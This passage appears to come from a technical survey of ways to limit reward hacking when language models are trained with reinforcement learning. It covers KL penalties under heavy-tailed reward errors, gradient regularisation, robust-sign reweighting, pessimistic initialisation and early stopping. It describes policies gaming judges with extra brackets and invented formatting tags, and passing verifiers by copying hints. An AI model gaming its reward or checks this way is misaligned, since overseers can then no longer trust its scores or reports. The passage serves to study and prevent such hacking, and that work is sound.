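A KL penalty assumes that the reward is least reliable for answers that the reference model would seldom give. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail completely. They write the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and ask how likely very large errors are. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

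Suppose the chance that an answer from the reference model has an error above t is 1/t². A policy could copy the reference model almost all the time, but once in 100,000 attempts give an answer whose error exceeds a million. Its average reward would rise by at least 10. The reference model gives such answers with probability 10⁻¹², so the KL divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × log(10⁷), which is less than 0.0002. The true value need not improve, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With even rarer and larger errors, the reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change of policy would produce a divergence of about 10, and the KL penalty would discourage it.

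Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any true value. They consider independence unlikely in practice. Both theorems concern which policies exist or are optimal, not which policies training will find.

Two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed when tested. A search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards, on strings that a chat model would almost never write. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a divergence of more than 13.

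A reward limited to 1 or 0 cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. Their objection therefore applies to learned reward models and not to ordinary RLVR, where the KL penalty is usually too weak to matter. In the earlier example, the reference model gave an accepted error with probability 0.1, so a policy that always gives that error has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. With *DeepSeek-R1*'s β of 0.001, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.0023, while raising acceptance from 30% to 100% adds 0.7. A stronger penalty also restrains useful learning, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it brought accepted errors back.

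### Preferring flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to the answer makes the score plummet. If two nearly identical answers deserve nearly identical scores, a reward that rates them very differently must be wrong about at least one.

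One method subtracts a multiple of ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where ∇J is the gradient of the average reward J. This favours policies whose reward barely changes when the weights change slightly. Computing the extra term exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method measures the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, measures the gradient again and divides the difference by the step size. Both measurements use the same sampled answers. In one experiment, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but sampling the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole training step became about 1% slower.

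The table separates the results by type of reward. The first four rows give accuracy on school word problems. The last three give the share of chat answers that a separate language model preferred to a reference answer.

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
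| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The largest gains came with a language model as judge. The judge had access to the correct answer, but the policy still exploited it by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The size of the gradient jumped when this hacking began, so such a jump could serve as a warning sign.

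With rule-based rewards, regularisation gained about three or four points, which had little to do with the reward accepting wrong answers. Part of the reward was for correct formatting, and without regularisation the small model concentrated on that part. On a harder set of mathematics problems, training without regularisation got worse after step 250 on all but the easiest fifth of the questions, where it kept improving slightly. Over the same period, the score on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with regularisation and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but the pattern is consistent. Ackermann and colleagues call it hacking, but an exact answer matcher marked the answers, so it is closer to narrowing.

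The theory fits mathematics poorly, as they acknowledge, because changing one digit of a correct answer makes it wrong. They also warn that the method might favour flat but incorrect peaks. This is a real danger with a reward of 1 or 0, because the gradient is zero whenever every answer passes, whether or not the answers are correct. A policy that always passes by copying a hint is therefore on a flat peak. When Moya and colleagues tried gradient regularisation in their bandit with a neural policy, accepted errors became more common. The method may keep training away from some hacks, but it does not push a policy away from one that works every time.

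Ackermann and colleagues also offer a new explanation for why reference resets, which Nvidia used in its long run, help. In theory, resetting the reference model several times leads to the same ideal policy as dividing β by the number of stages. But in their summarisation experiments, which used a learned reward model, no single value of β did as well as resets. They suggest that training for longer between resets lets the policy settle in a flatter region, where they found the reward model to be more accurate.

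### Trusting only robust signs

An error in the reward does most harm when it flips the sign of an answer's advantage, because GRPO then moves the answer's probability the wrong way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of answers whose advantage could easily have the wrong sign.

The method works only with a learned reward model of a particular form. Such a model turns an answer into a list of numbers v, multiplies these by a list of weights w and adds the results. If v̄ is the average list for the group, an answer's advantage is A = w·(v − v̄). Changing w by a distance d can change A by at most d × ‖v − v̄‖, so the smallest change that flips the sign is

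Δ = |A| / ‖v − v̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the amount of error in w that the designer wants to guard against. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two answers are each at distance 2 from the group average. An advantage of 0.6 gives Δ = 0.6/2 = 0.3, so the multiplier is 2/3 and the update shrinks by a third. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.1/2 = 0.05, so the multiplier is −1 and the update reverses. Such reversals are common by design, because the method sets ε so that Δ is smaller than ε for a chosen fraction of each batch.

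Ono and colleagues tested this method using a larger reward model as the ground truth, as Gao and colleagues had done. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method's answers beat human-written references 60.0% of the time, against 21.0% for ordinary training and 47.0% for the best rival method. With one Qwen model, however, it scored 66.0%, about the same as ordinary training, while a rival reached 78.3%. The method added negligible computing time.

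In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, the method's final true score was also higher than ordinary training's peak, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. But the method still needed a KL penalty, since both it and ordinary training collapsed when the penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method using the true score, which a team without a reliable judge could not do.

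None of this transfers directly to RLVR, because a test suite has no weights to perturb and Δ is therefore undefined. The method could work with a learned judge that scores answers in this way, but not with one that writes its verdict as text.

### Starting from a more cautious model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a model hacked more when its earlier training had kept it closer to well-tested behaviour. They first trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, at three levels of a setting that holds the model close to its reference. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning against a group of learned reward models. Hacking damage, which adds up the periods when the reward had grown more than true accuracy, rose from 31.1 at the weakest setting to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the strongest.

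This evidence is too weak to guide design. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure excludes periods when accuracy had grown more than the reward, which made up most of the training. The least cautious version's curve reached minus three million, which suggests that dividing by a starting reward near zero had made the scale meaningless. The penalty during reinforcement learning also increased with caution, so the versions differed in more than their starting points.

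The evidence also does not support Sahoo and colleagues' explanation that caution lowers entropy, leaving the model fewer ways to improve honestly. The three starting models had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with caution. Aphale and Liu's experiments are a better reason to check a starting model's entropy.

### Stopping early or repairing the reward

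Early stopping needs no extra training and works with any reward. It also limits damage from unidentified faults and from problems unrelated to the verifier, such as overfitting and unstable updates. It requires an independent measure of correctness, but this can be small. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* reports that choosing a checkpoint by the proxy score alone gave a result 0.129 below the best available, compared with 0.028 below when 64 verified answers were used.

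Early stopping does not always help. In two of the three proxy-only runs in that study, the best checkpoint was the untrained model. In Moya and colleagues' bandit, correctness also fell from the first step when half of the accepted answers were errors. In the robot experiments, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together from the earliest checkpoint tested, so no stopping point gave more successes without also giving more of these failures.

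Stopping early can also give up real gains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions with either a weak or a strong language model as judge. With the weak judge, the score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have kept its gains but missed the further gains seen with the strong judge. Larger models did not avoid the problem, since the weak judge's rate of undeserved credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes tested.

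When a faulty verifier causes the decline, the stronger evidence favours repairing the verifier. A better verifier does not fix declines with other causes. Varied instruction templates help when the model has become sensitive to wording, and skipping solved problems helps when its answers have become less varied. If a rubric cannot be fixed, randomly dropping some of its items may slow the decline.

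Stopping early also makes the repair more likely to work. Once the verifier rejects the old errors, the model can learn only from groups that contain a correct answer. Assuming the hint-copying model's success rate was similar on every prompt, GRPO reduced the share of its groups of eight that contained a correct answer from about 95% to about 16%. A team that repairs the verifier this late should return to an earlier checkpoint before resuming training.
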